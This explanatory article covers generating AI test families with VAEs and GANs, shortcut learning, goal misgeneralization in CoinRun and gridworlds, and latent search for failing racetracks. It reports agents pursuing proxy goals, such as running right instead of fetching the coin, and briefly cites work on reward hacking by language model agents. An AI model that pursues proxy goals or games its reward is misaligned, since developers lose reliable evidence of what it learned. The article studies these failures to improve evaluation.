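# Generating families of AI evaluation tasks with VAEs and GANs

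## How a generative model can produce a family of tests

Developers usually measure an AI system with a benchmark, a collection of test cases with known right answers. Most are *fixed benchmarks*, which use the same cases for every system on every run. This makes scores easy to compare, but it also means a system can score well with a *shortcut rule*, one that gives right answers on the training and benchmark cases but not on the task in general. For example, if nearly every handwritten 7 in the training data leans to the right, a program can learn to identify 7s by their lean. The benchmark will not reveal this if its 7s lean the same way.

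One remedy is to test on a *task family*, a set of test cases that share a goal and differ in stated attributes. An *attribute* is any feature of a case that a tester can vary, such as the background of a photograph, the number of objects on a table or the curvature of a racetrack. The *system under test* is the classifier, agent, robot policy or language model the tester is evaluating. A tester can use a family to find, for example, the slant at which a digit classifier begins to fail, which a single benchmark score cannot show.

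Programmers can write some families of tests by hand, as a script with a setting for each attribute. Handwriting and photographs have no such settings. Even where a script exists, it can be hard to optimise. *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a paper on testing agents that learn from reward, notes this problem with rule-based scripts that have few parameters. Another way to build a family is to use a generative model, a neural network that produces new data resembling its training data. In this role, the model is called the *generator*.

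The idea came from several fields. Software testers wanted images that classifiers get wrong, reinforcement learning researchers wanted environments in which agents do badly, and others wanted datasets with known attributes. For *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, for example, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) made a set of celebrity faces that vary in smiling, age and hair colour by moving through the internal codes of an existing generative model. Much of the early work used either a variational autoencoder or a generative adversarial network.

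### The variational autoencoder

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which consists of two neural networks trained together. A 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit, for example, is a list of 784 brightness values. The *encoder* turns this list into a much shorter one, perhaps ten or twenty numbers long, called the *latent code*. The *decoder* turns a latent code back into an image. The space of all such codes is the *latent space*.

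For each image, the encoder gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every entry of the code. Training then draws each entry at random as z = μ + σε, where ε is noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because all the randomness is in ε, z varies smoothly with μ and σ, so ordinary gradient methods can adjust the encoder as well as the decoder.

Training raises the following quantity, averaged over the images in the training set:

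L(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here x is the image and z is its latent code. q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over plausible codes for that image, and E is the average over codes drawn from that distribution. p(x|z) is the probability the decoder assigns to the original image given the code. The *prior* p(z) is a distribution over codes that the designer chooses in advance, normally a standard bell curve in each dimension. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero only when the two are identical.

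The term E[log p(x|z)] is high when the decoder can recover the image from the code. The KL term penalizes codes that stray from the prior. For bell curves, each entry of the code adds ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²) to the penalty. An entry with μ = 0 and σ = 1 matches the prior and adds nothing, while one with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 adds about 0.82. Training can still lead the encoder to record something useful about the image, such as how far the digit leans, but the penalty discourages it from recording detail that does not help reconstruction. Kingma and Welling show that L(x) never exceeds log p(x), the log-probability that the whole model gives to the image, so training raises a lower bound on that log-probability.

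The KL penalty is important for test generation because it draws the codes towards a known distribution. A tester can sample a new code from that distribution, the prior, and have a fair chance of decoding it into a digit that nobody wrote. A network trained on reconstruction alone could leave gaps between its codes in the latent space, and a code from a gap might decode to a smudge.

### The generative adversarial network

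The generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, has no encoder. One network, G, turns a random code z into an image G(z). A second network, the *discriminator* D, takes an image and gives the probability that it came from the training data and not from G. Goodfellow and colleagues compare G to counterfeiters and D to the police. The objective is

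min over G, max over D, of V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The average in E[log D(x)] is over real images x, and the one in E[log(1 − D(G(z)))] is over random codes z. Training adjusts D to raise V by giving real images high probabilities and generated images low ones. It adjusts G to lower V. Suppose D gives every real image 0.9 and every generated one 0.1. Then V is log 0.9 + log 0.9, or about −0.21. If G improves until D can do no better than assign ½ to every image, V drops to −log 4, about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that this is the lowest V that G can reach against an ideal discriminator, and that G reaches it only when generated images have exactly the same distribution as the training data.

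The proof assumes that training can adjust the distribution of images directly, but real training adjusts network weights. The later *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) states plainly that the convergence results do not apply in that case. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves warned that if G trains too long without updates to D, it can map many different codes to the same image. A tester may then get only a handful of distinct cases from a thousand codes, and the family will look far larger than it is.

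With a VAE, a tester can encode a real test image whose right answer is on record and look at nearby codes, whereas a plain GAN offers only random starting codes. A VAE also gives a probability for a finished image, at least approximately, which a plain GAN does not. But GAN images often look more realistic, as Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) explain in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*.

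### Asking for a particular case

Neither basic design lets a tester choose which digit to generate, but conditional generation does. In *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, Mirza and Osindero (2014) gave both networks a label y, replacing D(x) and G(z) in the objective with D(x|y) and G(z|y). For the label 7, the discriminator now compares real 7s with generated 7s, so G can lower V only by producing images that fit the label. Their digit generator took 100 random numbers and a label and returned a 784-pixel image. Its images fitted the data worse than an ordinary GAN's on a rough likelihood estimate (132 against 225), and they presented the work as a proof of concept.

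VAEs can be extended in the same way. In *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models*, Kingma, Rezende and colleagues (2014) gave the decoder a class label alongside the latent code. With handwritten digits, the label specifies the digit, so the code can represent the writing style. Changing the label while keeping the code fixed produces different digits in the same handwriting.

This is close to what a test family needs, because the label serves as the recorded answer and the code supplies the variation. Mirza and Osindero note that y can be any extra information, so a tester with measurements of slant could condition on slant too. Without such measurements, the tester has to search for a direction in latent space along which slant changes, and thickness may well change along it too. When one attribute changes although only another is meant to vary, the two are said to show *entanglement*.

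Diffusion models are a later alternative to VAEs and GANs. According to the survey *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026), training adds noise to an image in many small steps until only noise remains, and a network learns to reverse the steps, typically by predicting the noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and applies the learned steps in turn. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) showed that this approach could produce high-quality images. Maryam and colleagues say that diffusion models train more steadily than GANs and are less likely to collapse onto a few outputs. Many diffusion models also accept a written prompt, so a tester can request "a photograph of a dog on a beach" without training a model. The starting noise then takes the place of the latent code.

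### From a generator to a test

Whichever generator a tester uses, the procedure runs roughly as follows.

1. Train the generator on examples from the domain, or take one that already exists.
2. Choose latent codes, along with labels or prompts if the generator accepts them.
3. Decode the codes into test cases.
4. Check the cases and discard the bad ones.
5. Run the system under test on the rest.
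6. Report the results attribute by attribute.

A tester can choose codes at random, which gives an estimate of how often the system fails on the kinds of cases the generator tends to produce. *Latent search* means searching the latent space for codes with a desired property, usually that the system fails on the decoded case. For example, Maryam and colleagues score each image by the classifier's confidence in the right answer minus its highest confidence in any wrong one, and alter the codes until the score becomes negative. This kind of search finds failures quickly, but the share of failures among the cases it visits does not estimate how often the system fails in general. A tester can also aim for coverage. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) describes CIT4DNN, a tool that divides a VAE's latent space so that the tests cover many combinations of features, including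 rare ones.

VAE variants are still used to generate tests. In *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) encode a real image, shift its code part of the way towards the code of an image from another class, decode the result and run the classifier on it. They count a case as revealing a fault if the prediction differs from the one for the original image. They note that such a change is not necessarily an error, since the shift may have altered what the image shows.

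That caveat is the reason for step 4. A classifier assigns a class to any image of the right size, even a meaningless one, so without a check, a meaningless image could be mistaken for a finding about the system under test. A generated case must belong to the domain (*validity*), and its recorded answer must still be correct (*label preservation*). Maryam and colleagues show how each can fail with digits. An image that started as a 9 may clearly become a different digit, or it may stop being a digit. Tasks for agents also need *solvability*, which means that some agent could complete them, because we learn nothing about an agent by putting it in a maze whose exit is walled off.

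Automatic checks help, but they also miss some problems. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) used a VAE to filter out unlikely inputs and reported that the filter eliminated invalid tests. But the same VAE decided which tests counted as invalid. The result shows that the filter can steer test generation, but it doesn't show how often a person would agree with the filter.

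### A worked example: 125 kinds of digit

Suppose a tester is evaluating a handwritten-digit classifier with a generator that can set three attributes: slant (−30, −15, 0, 15 or 30 degrees), stroke thickness (1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 pixels) and height (12, 14, 16, 18 or 20 pixels). This gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations. Suppose also that the classifier's training images covered 40 of these combinations, and that every value of each attribute appears in at least one of those 40.

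The tester should first check whether the generator's output matches the settings. *Morpho-MNIST* (Castro, Tan and colleagues, 2018) provides software for measuring digits in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The software enlarges an image, thins the strokes to a skeleton and takes thickness as twice the average distance from skeleton to edge. It computes slant as the sideways shear needed to make the digit upright. For width it fits a slanted frame, because an upright box would overstate the width of leaning digits. These measurements work on both real and generated digits. They also reveal a problem with the example. The makers of MNIST scaled its digits to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, so height hardly varies, and a generator trained on the unmodified collection would have had little chance to learn five sizes. The tester would have to rescale the training images first.

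With 20 images for each combination, the test has 2,500 images. Suppose the classifier misreads every digit that has both the thickest strokes and the smallest size, and no others. It fails on five combinations, one for each slant, which comes to 100 images, so overall accuracy is 96 per cent. Accuracy is also 96 per cent at every slant. It is 80 per cent for the thickest strokes and 100 per cent for the other thicknesses, and it is likewise 80 per cent for the smallest digits and 100 per cent for the other sizes. Only a table that crosses thickness with size shows the cell where accuracy is zero.

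### Four kinds of novelty

The digits also help distinguish four things people may mean by a "new" test case. Each is a matter of degree in practice, but they require very different things of a system.

A *new instance* is a fresh image from one of the 40 familiar combinations, so only its pixels are new. A benchmark whose test images come from the same source as its training images mostly tests performance on new instances.

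A *new combination of familiar values* is an image from one of the other 85 cells, such as a digit that leans 30 degrees, has strokes five pixels thick and is 12 pixels high. The classifier was trained on images with each of these values, but on none with all three. *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018) set up this kind of test for a VAE variant by removing combinations such as thick 7s or narrow 0s from the training data. The need for such tests grows quickly with the number of attributes, because adding a fourth attribute with five values would increase the number of combinations from 125 to 625.

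A slant of 45 degrees is a *value outside the trained range*, so no rearrangement of the training images contains it. A slant of 7 degrees is a milder case, an unseen value between two seen ones. Schott and colleagues test this case separately and call it interpolation.

A tester can introduce a *new rule or goal* while using familiar images, for example by asking for the digit one higher than the one shown, or whether the digit leans left. This changes the instructions and the answer key, and a generator trained only on pictures of digits has no latent code for that change. A person or a different kind of generator has to write the new rule.

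Schott and colleagues measured how much the distinction matters for the first three. They trained more than 2,000 models, using 17 approaches, to read off attributes such as size, colour and position from images, with about 30 per cent of the images for training and the rest for testing. Compared with a random split, performance fell sharply when the test images held new combinations, in-between values or values beyond the range. The drop was largest on photographs of real objects attached to a robotic finger. On simple rendered rooms, new combinations and in-between values lowered performance much less. When a value was beyond the trained range, the models gave answers closer to the training average, as our classifier would if it estimated a 45-degree slant as 25 degrees. Estimates of the other attributes in the same image stayed fairly accurate. A good score on new instances is therefore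 weak evidence about the other kinds.

The same distinctions apply to agents. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that a *context* is a set of values that the environment draws at the start of an episode and then keeps fixed. These values could include gravity or the layout of a track. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that, in a single test, one attribute can be outside the trained range while another stays inside it.

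### Out-of-distribution for which model?

Many papers describe novel test cases as *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike the data a model was trained on. Papers that use the term need to specify which model they mean. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for detecting such cases, defines data as out-of-distribution only with respect to a stated reference distribution.

Whether a test set is out-of-distribution depends on the model's training data. ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, was hard for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection consisting mostly of photographs. CLIP, a model that learns from images and captions gathered from the web, later did remarkably well on it. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) examined the training data and found that drawings, paintings and similar renditions made up at least 0.4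 per cent of ImageNet's training images, but at least 7.9 per cent, or some 16 million pictures, of a web collection used to train CLIP models. ImageNet-Sketch was therefore not out-of-distribution for those models. When the researchers trained CLIP on 57 million images, all of them natural, it did noticeably worse on renditions.

Sketches can also be new to a model in more than one way. Its training data may contain no sketches, or it may contain sketches and dogs but no sketches of dogs. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) separates these cases by training CLIP on different mixtures of styles and testing every version on the same images.

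Generated tests involve two trained models, so a report should state whether a test is out-of-distribution for each of them. In the digit example, 85 of the 125 combinations were missing from the classifier's training. If the generator trained on all 125, those 85 are out-of-distribution for the classifier but routine for the generator, which is the easier case. If both trained on the same 40, the generator has to produce kinds of digits that were not in its training data, and whether VAEs and GANs can do that is a separate empirical question. The classifier might then give a wrong answer only because the generator drew a bad digit. With a large pretrained system, the opposite risk is that a case at the very edge of what a small generator can produce resembles thousands of images in the system's training data.

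## Agents and classifiers that learned the wrong rule from fixed tests

Training data rarely settles which rule a system should learn, and this is how a system can do well on a fixed benchmark for the wrong reason. The argument has three premises:

1. Several rules fit the training cases.
2. When the test cases resemble the training cases, those rules score about equally well on the test too.
3. Training may favour whichever rule is easiest to learn, whether or not the developer had it in mind.

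So a high score doesn't show whether the system learned the intended rule or a shortcut rule. To find out, someone has to test it on cases where the rules give different answers.

The third premise most needs evidence. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gives two reasons to expect it to hold. A substitute rule may depend on features that are simpler or that the network picks up more readily. It may also bring reward more often during training. The paper compares this with evolution, which selects for descendants, although people tend to care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

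Suppose a benchmark has 500 photographs of dogs and 500 of cats. In 950 of the 1,000, the background matches the animal, with dogs on grass and cats on carpet. A classifier that looks only at the background scores 95 per cent. Another classifier looks at the animal and gets 93 per cent right on any background, so it ranks second. In a balanced family, where each animal appears equally often on grass and on carpet, the background classifier scores 50 per cent and the animal classifier still scores 93. The background classifier's score equals the share of matching backgrounds, so any family in which that share is below 93 per cent ranks the two correctly.

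A system can also mix the two rules. One that gets 99 per cent of the matching photographs right and 60 per cent of the others would score 97 per cent on the benchmark, higher than either of the other two systems, and 79.5 per cent on the balanced family. In this example, scoring the 50 mismatched photographs separately would reveal the problem without a generator, but some benchmarks contain no mismatched cases.

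### Lava that moved by one cell

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gave an early demonstration using *gridworlds*, boards of cells on which an agent moves up, down, left or right. The paper's gridworlds test the safety of agents that learn from reward. In one, a bridge crosses a lake of lava. The agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per step, for up to 100 steps. It trains on a single layout and is tested with the bridge one cell higher or lower.

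Agents trained for a million steps with two standard learning algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points on the shifted layout. Some ran straight at the lava, and some bumped into the same wall for the whole episode, which loses 100 points.

With only one training layout, "repeat these moves" and "cross without touching the lava" earn the same reward. Leike and colleagues deliberately used one layout because the test would have been fairly ordinary for an agent trained on many lava worlds. They describe two policies that would pass. One detects the lava and steers around it, while the other stays as far from the lava as it can throughout, in case something has moved. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that language models also did very badly on this task at first but did well after training on it.

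### Levels an agent has never played

In 2018 researchers still commonly trained and tested game-playing agents on the same levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a game called CoinRun to measure how much overfitting this practice concealed. A character starts at the left end of a level and must reach a coin at the right end, which is the only source of reward. Touching an obstacle kills the character. A script builds each level from a number, so the supply is practically unlimited. CoinRun is therefore a task family, though its levels come from a script rather than a generative model.

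The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on an unlimited stream of levels, then tested them on levels they had not seen. They did this with a small neural network and a deeper one. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
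|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 98 | 85 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

After training on 500 levels, the two networks scored about one point apart on those levels and nearly ten points apart on new ones. As the number of training levels rose from 100 to 16,000, the small network's score on them fell by ten points, while its score on new levels rose by 21. Choosing among these agents by their scores on training levels would have meant picking the one that did worst on new levels.

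Testing agents on new levels also made some remedies worth trying. Dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training, was uncommon in reinforcement learning. Cobbe and colleagues suggest this was because it brings no visible benefit when agents are trained and tested on the same levels. In CoinRun, dropout narrowed the gap in performance between familiar and new levels, and adding randomness to the agent's actions helped more.

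The follow-up, Procgen, applied the approach to 16 games. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) found that agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they performed as well on new levels as on the training levels. The script that generates the levels is designed to make every level solvable but does not guarantee it; the researchers believed that more than 99 per cent were.

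They also tried a fixed sequence of levels, which roughly imitates the Atari games that were long the field's standard benchmark. The agent began every episode at level one and moved on whenever it succeeded. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers then chose levels at random, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general. The researchers call the earlier success an "illusion of meaningful progress". Procgen later became the basis of a public competition on generalization, described in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021).

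An average score also doesn't show how an agent fails. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) counted running out of time, which they treated as an acceptable failure, separately from entering lava, which they treated as a catastrophe. Their gridworlds were 5×5, with one lava cell and one goal. Agents that performed perfectly in training still walked into lava in unseen grids, and a standard agent did so even after training on 1,000 grids.

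Averaging the estimates of nine separately trained networks made catastrophes rarer in these grids, and so did adding a classifier that blocked any move it predicted would end in lava. But with more than 100 training grids, agents that used the classifier reached the goal less often than the standard agent, possibly because the classifier also blocked safe moves.

Averaging helped in the grid, but in a simplified CoinRun where lava was the only hazard, combining the decisions of five agents did not significantly reduce catastrophes. Kenton and colleagues suspect that timing explains the difference. In the grid, the agent makes the fatal move immediately before the lava, whereas in CoinRun it jumps and, once airborne, cannot avoid the lava. Disagreement among the five agents did help predict a fall, mainly when they had trained on only ten levels and the fall was one step away.

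### The coin that moved

CoinRun tests agents on levels they did not see in training, but the coin is at the right-hand end of every training and test level. The rules "get the coin" and "run right" therefore earn the same score, and adding more levels of this kind will not show which one an agent learned.

Langosco and colleagues separated them by training agents with the coin at the end of the level, next to a wall, and then placing it at a random spot that the agent could reach. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they ran to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The lava agents instead stopped doing anything sensible.

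The paper also defines this distinction formally. Let τ be a record of what the agent did. Let p_agt(τ) be the probability of that record averaged over agents that each pursue some goal, and p_dev(τ) its probability averaged over policies that need not pursue any goal. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is, on average, greater than p_dev(τ). The second condition means that the agent's behaviour is more likely if we assume it pursues some goal than if we don't.

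The researchers calculated both quantities in a small gridworld where any open square could be the goal. They report them as negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a more probable record. For an agent that kept walking to the goal's old location, the figures were 14.1 with a goal and 30 without. For an agent that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed, they were 72 with a goal and 69 without. The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger worlds, and in CoinRun they inferred the goal from behaviour.

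The agent might have been heading for the end wall rather than just running right, so the researchers made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time. The *critic*, the part of the agent that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. So the part that chose actions had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being near the wall.

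Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels made the agents far better at finding moved coins, and more randomisation helped further. CoinRun's script already varied the layout and obstacles of every level, but it always put the coin at the right-hand end. Similarly, a generated family of tasks can vary in many ways and still let a shortcut rule work if the tester doesn't vary the attribute on which the rule depends.

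The researchers found similar behaviour in other games:

- In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner, agents went to that corner even after the cheese had moved. When training placed the cheese anywhere within a region around the corner, agents still used location as a guide until the region was quite large.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually went for the gem (89 per cent of 102 trials), so it had generalised by colour.
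- In a game that rewarded only the opening of chests, agents trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, they went out of their way to collect them all, including those they had no use for.

The last case matters for the argument because collecting keys was never a perfect match for the intended goal, only a good one.

Later work supports the main result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level went on to find coins anywhere. Scores on this test need careful interpretation because an agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident. A paper also titled *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.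 The paper also describes an agent that kept learning in the new levels without any reward and went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

Another possible remedy is to let the agent ask a supervisor for help. Trinh and Nguyen (2024) found in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* that this consistently improved results in CoinRun. But when the agent's decision to ask depended on its internal state, it asked only after making a mistake. That state seemed not to represent the coin at all. This fits the third premise, since an agent that is rewarded for running right has little reason to learn what a coin looks like.

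### Faces with words on them

The same ambiguity can arise with images. The company Aligned AI made the HappyFaces datasets, in which each picture shows a face with a word written on it. In the labelled data, smiling faces always have the word HAPPY and the other faces always have SAD. A classifier could learn to judge the expression or to read the word, and either rule would get every labelled picture right. The two rules give different answers for a smiling face marked SAD, and which answer is correct depends on whether the classifier was meant to recognise emotions or read text.

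HappyFaces therefore requires two classifiers, one for each rule. Developers also receive unlabelled pictures, some of which have a word that doesn't match the face. The score is the average accuracy of the two classifiers across all four combinations of face and word. A system that learned only the text rule and used it for both classifiers would get 100 per cent on one and 50 per cent on the other, so only scores above the 75 per cent average are evidence that a system has learned more than that rule. Methods differ in how many mismatched pictures they need. DivDis, an existing method, tended to work best when about half of the unlabelled pictures were mismatched. Once a system has both classifiers, a person can identify the intended one by labelling a single mismatched picture.

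### Are these tests too contrived?

All of these tests are contrived, because a designer chose training cases that fit more than one rule and then chose test cases to exploit that ambiguity. For example, one test uses a lava lake whose bridge has moved by one cell, a situation nobody expects an agent to face in deployment.

Simple scenarios do limit confounding, though. If a household robot fails in a new kitchen, the cause might be the lighting, the height of the counter, an unfamiliar kettle or a worn gripper. In the lava world, only the position of the bridge has changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this logic more systematically by changing one component of a gridworld at a time. One test moves the agent's starting position but leaves the target and obstacles in place. In another, previously fixed obstacles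 move one cell at every step.

Leike and colleagues also defend their gridworlds as minimum checks. They argue that an algorithm that behaves unsafely in a very simple world is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one. They acknowledge that a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there is none.

One reasonable objection to the minimum-check argument is that an agent that has seen only one layout has no evidence that lava lakes come in different shapes, so its failure may reflect its training more than the algorithm. Langosco and colleagues accept something close to this. Their training levels are consistent with more than one goal, and they say that an agent will then learn the wrong one unless the algorithm happens to be biased towards the right one. The experiments do show which rule these algorithms tend to learn when the data fits more than one, and that the usual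 test does not reveal this tendency. They don't measure how often real benchmarks have this flaw.

### A second ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied an ordinary benchmark in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They built a new test set for ImageNet by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and paid online workers to pick out those that showed the right object. Then they ran classifiers from about a decade of research on 10,000 of the new images.

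Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model on the original test went from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent. For comparison, the researchers put the loss at about five years of progress in the field. But the ranking hardly changed, and a straight line described the relationship well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored 70 per cent on the original test would score about 57.5 on the new one, and a model that scored 80 per cent would score about 68.6, so a ten-point lead becomes an eleven-point lead. This is evidence against a common worry about fixed benchmarks, that years of competition had fitted the models to those particular test images. If so, later models should have lost more accuracy than earlier ones, but they lost slightly less. Recht and colleagues note, however, that over-fitting that caused about the same drop in every model's accuracy would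 not show up in the ranking.

With 10,000 images, chance could move accuracy by only about one point either way, so it doesn't explain most of the drop. The researchers' leading hypothesis is that the new images were slightly harder. To test the effect of image selection, they made three test sets from the same pool of photographs and checked the labels in all three. The sets differed in how often workers had picked the images as examples of their class. Where workers had picked an image 73 per cent of the time on average, accuracy was 11.8 points below the original test. At 85 per cent it was 3.2 points below, and at 93 per cent it was 2.1 points above. The way images were selected therefore moved accuracy by about 14 points, and most readers of a benchmark would never hear about that choice.

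The stable ranking weakens a strong version of the argument, which holds that high scores mostly reflect the particular benchmark. It provides much less evidence about shortcut rules, because the new photographs came from the same source as the old ones. If dogs on Flickr tend to stand on grass, they do so in both test sets. In the dog and cat example, a second sample of 1,000 photographs would again give scores of about 95 and 93 per cent, and the ranking would still be wrong.

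A reversal in the rankings also requires models that rely on different rules. Most of the models here were similar networks trained on the same images. On CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark that Recht and colleagues also rebuilt, such networks shared many of their errors. The replication supports using a fixed benchmark to rank similar systems on similar images, but it gives little reason to trust the absolute scores or comparisons between systems that work differently.

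### Tasks the developers could not foresee

A developer could beat HappyFaces by cropping each picture and training one classifier on the face and the other on the word. That would show only that the developer knew which features mattered. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues from cases like this one that a test of broad ability should consist of tasks that are new to both the system and its developers. He calls the ability to handle such tasks *developer-aware generalization*.

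His reason is that developers can get a high score on any task they know about in advance, either by writing their own knowledge of the task into the system or by supplying enormous amounts of training data. Chollet imagines a lookup table that stores situations with a good action for each, and treats any new situation like the most similar stored one. Given enough data, it could master any video game, but that data wouldn't help it play a different one.

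By this standard, CoinRun tests very little. Its new levels come from a distribution the developers already know, and because the script is public, they can generate as much training data as they like. Chollet would have an independent arbiter write variants of a game that play differently, keep them from the developers, and measure how much practice a system needs to reach a given level of skill on each. This would test how a system handles a new rule or goal, which new levels of the same game don't test.

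Chollet made his own benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, from puzzles that use coloured grids. Each puzzle gives about three worked examples of a transformation, which the test-taker has to apply to a new grid. People designed most of the 1,000 puzzles by hand, and 200 are private. Chollet avoided generating all the puzzles from one fixed program because that would limit their variety, and someone who worked out how the program operated could solve every puzzle without the ability they are supposed to test.

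This objection also applies to a VAE or a GAN. Once training ends, the generator is a fixed program, though much harder to read than a script. A developer who had a copy could train a system on its output until the system was familiar with the whole family of tasks. Keeping the generator private would help, as would retraining it on new material.

Handwritten puzzles take a lot of work and may overlap in ways their designers miss. As an alternative, Chollet proposes a "teacher" program that keeps learning and generates tasks for the system under test, which he calls the "student". The teacher would search for tasks that are new and difficult for that student but still within its reach. It would draw on an outside source of complexity, such as the real world, to keep the tasks from becoming repetitive.

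Chollet offers this as a suggestion, not a finished system. It would lose one of the main advantages of a fixed benchmark, easily comparable scores, because students with different abilities would receive different tasks. It is also hard in practice to establish that a task is solvable before any student has solved it.

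## Racetracks generated by a VAE to find where a driving agent fails

A program like Chollet's teacher needs a space of tasks to search. In *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Everett, Cobb, Markham and Roberts (2019) searched the latent space of a VAE. Their agents trained on a new layout in every episode, unlike the lava agents, which saw only one. That leaves far more layouts than anyone can test. Testers usually average the agent's score over a random sample of layouts, which gives little information about the ones where it fails.

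The researchers used two games. In the first, an agent drives a particle around a closed track by pushing it in one of four directions at each step. The agent earns reward in proportion to the particle's speed along the track and loses 0.2 points per step. An episode lasts at most 300 steps. Leaving the track ends it early with a 300-point penalty, five times the total step penalty for a full episode.

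In the second game, four agents gather resources on a grid with walls. Each agent gets one point for every resource it takes. Resources grow back faster when other resources remain nearby, so the group does better in the long run if it leaves some untouched, but each agent has a reason to take them before the other agents do.

An existing script supplied 10,000 tracks, which the researchers shrank to images of 64 by 64 pixels. There was no script for the gathering game, so they wrote one and made 10,000 maps with it. The VAE learned to compress a layout into a latent code of ten numbers, and its decoder became the generator. Some decoded layouts might not work as games, so the researchers replaced each decoded track with the most similar track from the script and adjusted each gathering map to contain a fixed number of resources.

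### Searching ten numbers

The search looks for the code

z* = argmax over z of M(G(z), T(z))

G(z) is the layout that the generator makes from code z, and T(z) is a record of what the agents do in it. M is a score that the tester chooses. It can be the agent's reward with the sign reversed, to find the track where the agent does worst, or the crash rate, to find tracks that cause crashes. The agents do not learn during the search.

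There is no formula for how M changes with z, so the only way to evaluate a code is to decode it and run the agents. The researchers ran the agents eight times on each layout and averaged the results, because a single run would be misleading. If an agent had an 11 per cent chance of crashing on every track and a tester tried 21 tracks once each, there would be a 91 per cent chance of at least one crash, which would steer the search towards a track that was no worse than the others. The chance of the agent crashing in all eight runs on a given track would be about one in 47 million.

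The researchers compared two search methods. One was the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). In each round, it samples a batch of codes, here 21, from a Gaussian distribution over the latent space. It then shifts the distribution towards the codes that scored best, widening it in promising directions and narrowing it in others. With eight runs per layout, one round takes 168 episodes.

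Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model of the score to the results so far. For any untried code, the model predicts a score and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The method then picks a code whose predicted score is high, or one whose prediction is so uncertain that the true score might be high.

Both methods found many tracks with rewards far below the average. CMA-ES found more tracks with very low rewards, but Bayesian optimisation needed only a fifth as many samples. The better choice depends on how long an episode takes to run. *Representation Improvement in Latent Space for Search-Based Testing of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Humeniuk and Khomh, 2025) reports that one simulated drone flight takes four to five minutes. At that rate, 168 flights in sequence would take 11 to 14 hours, and a search needs many rounds.

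### What the worst track reveals

The table gives average rewards, which the researchers scaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Game | Worst layout found | Average of 1,000 random layouts | Best layout found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Gathering | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.92 |

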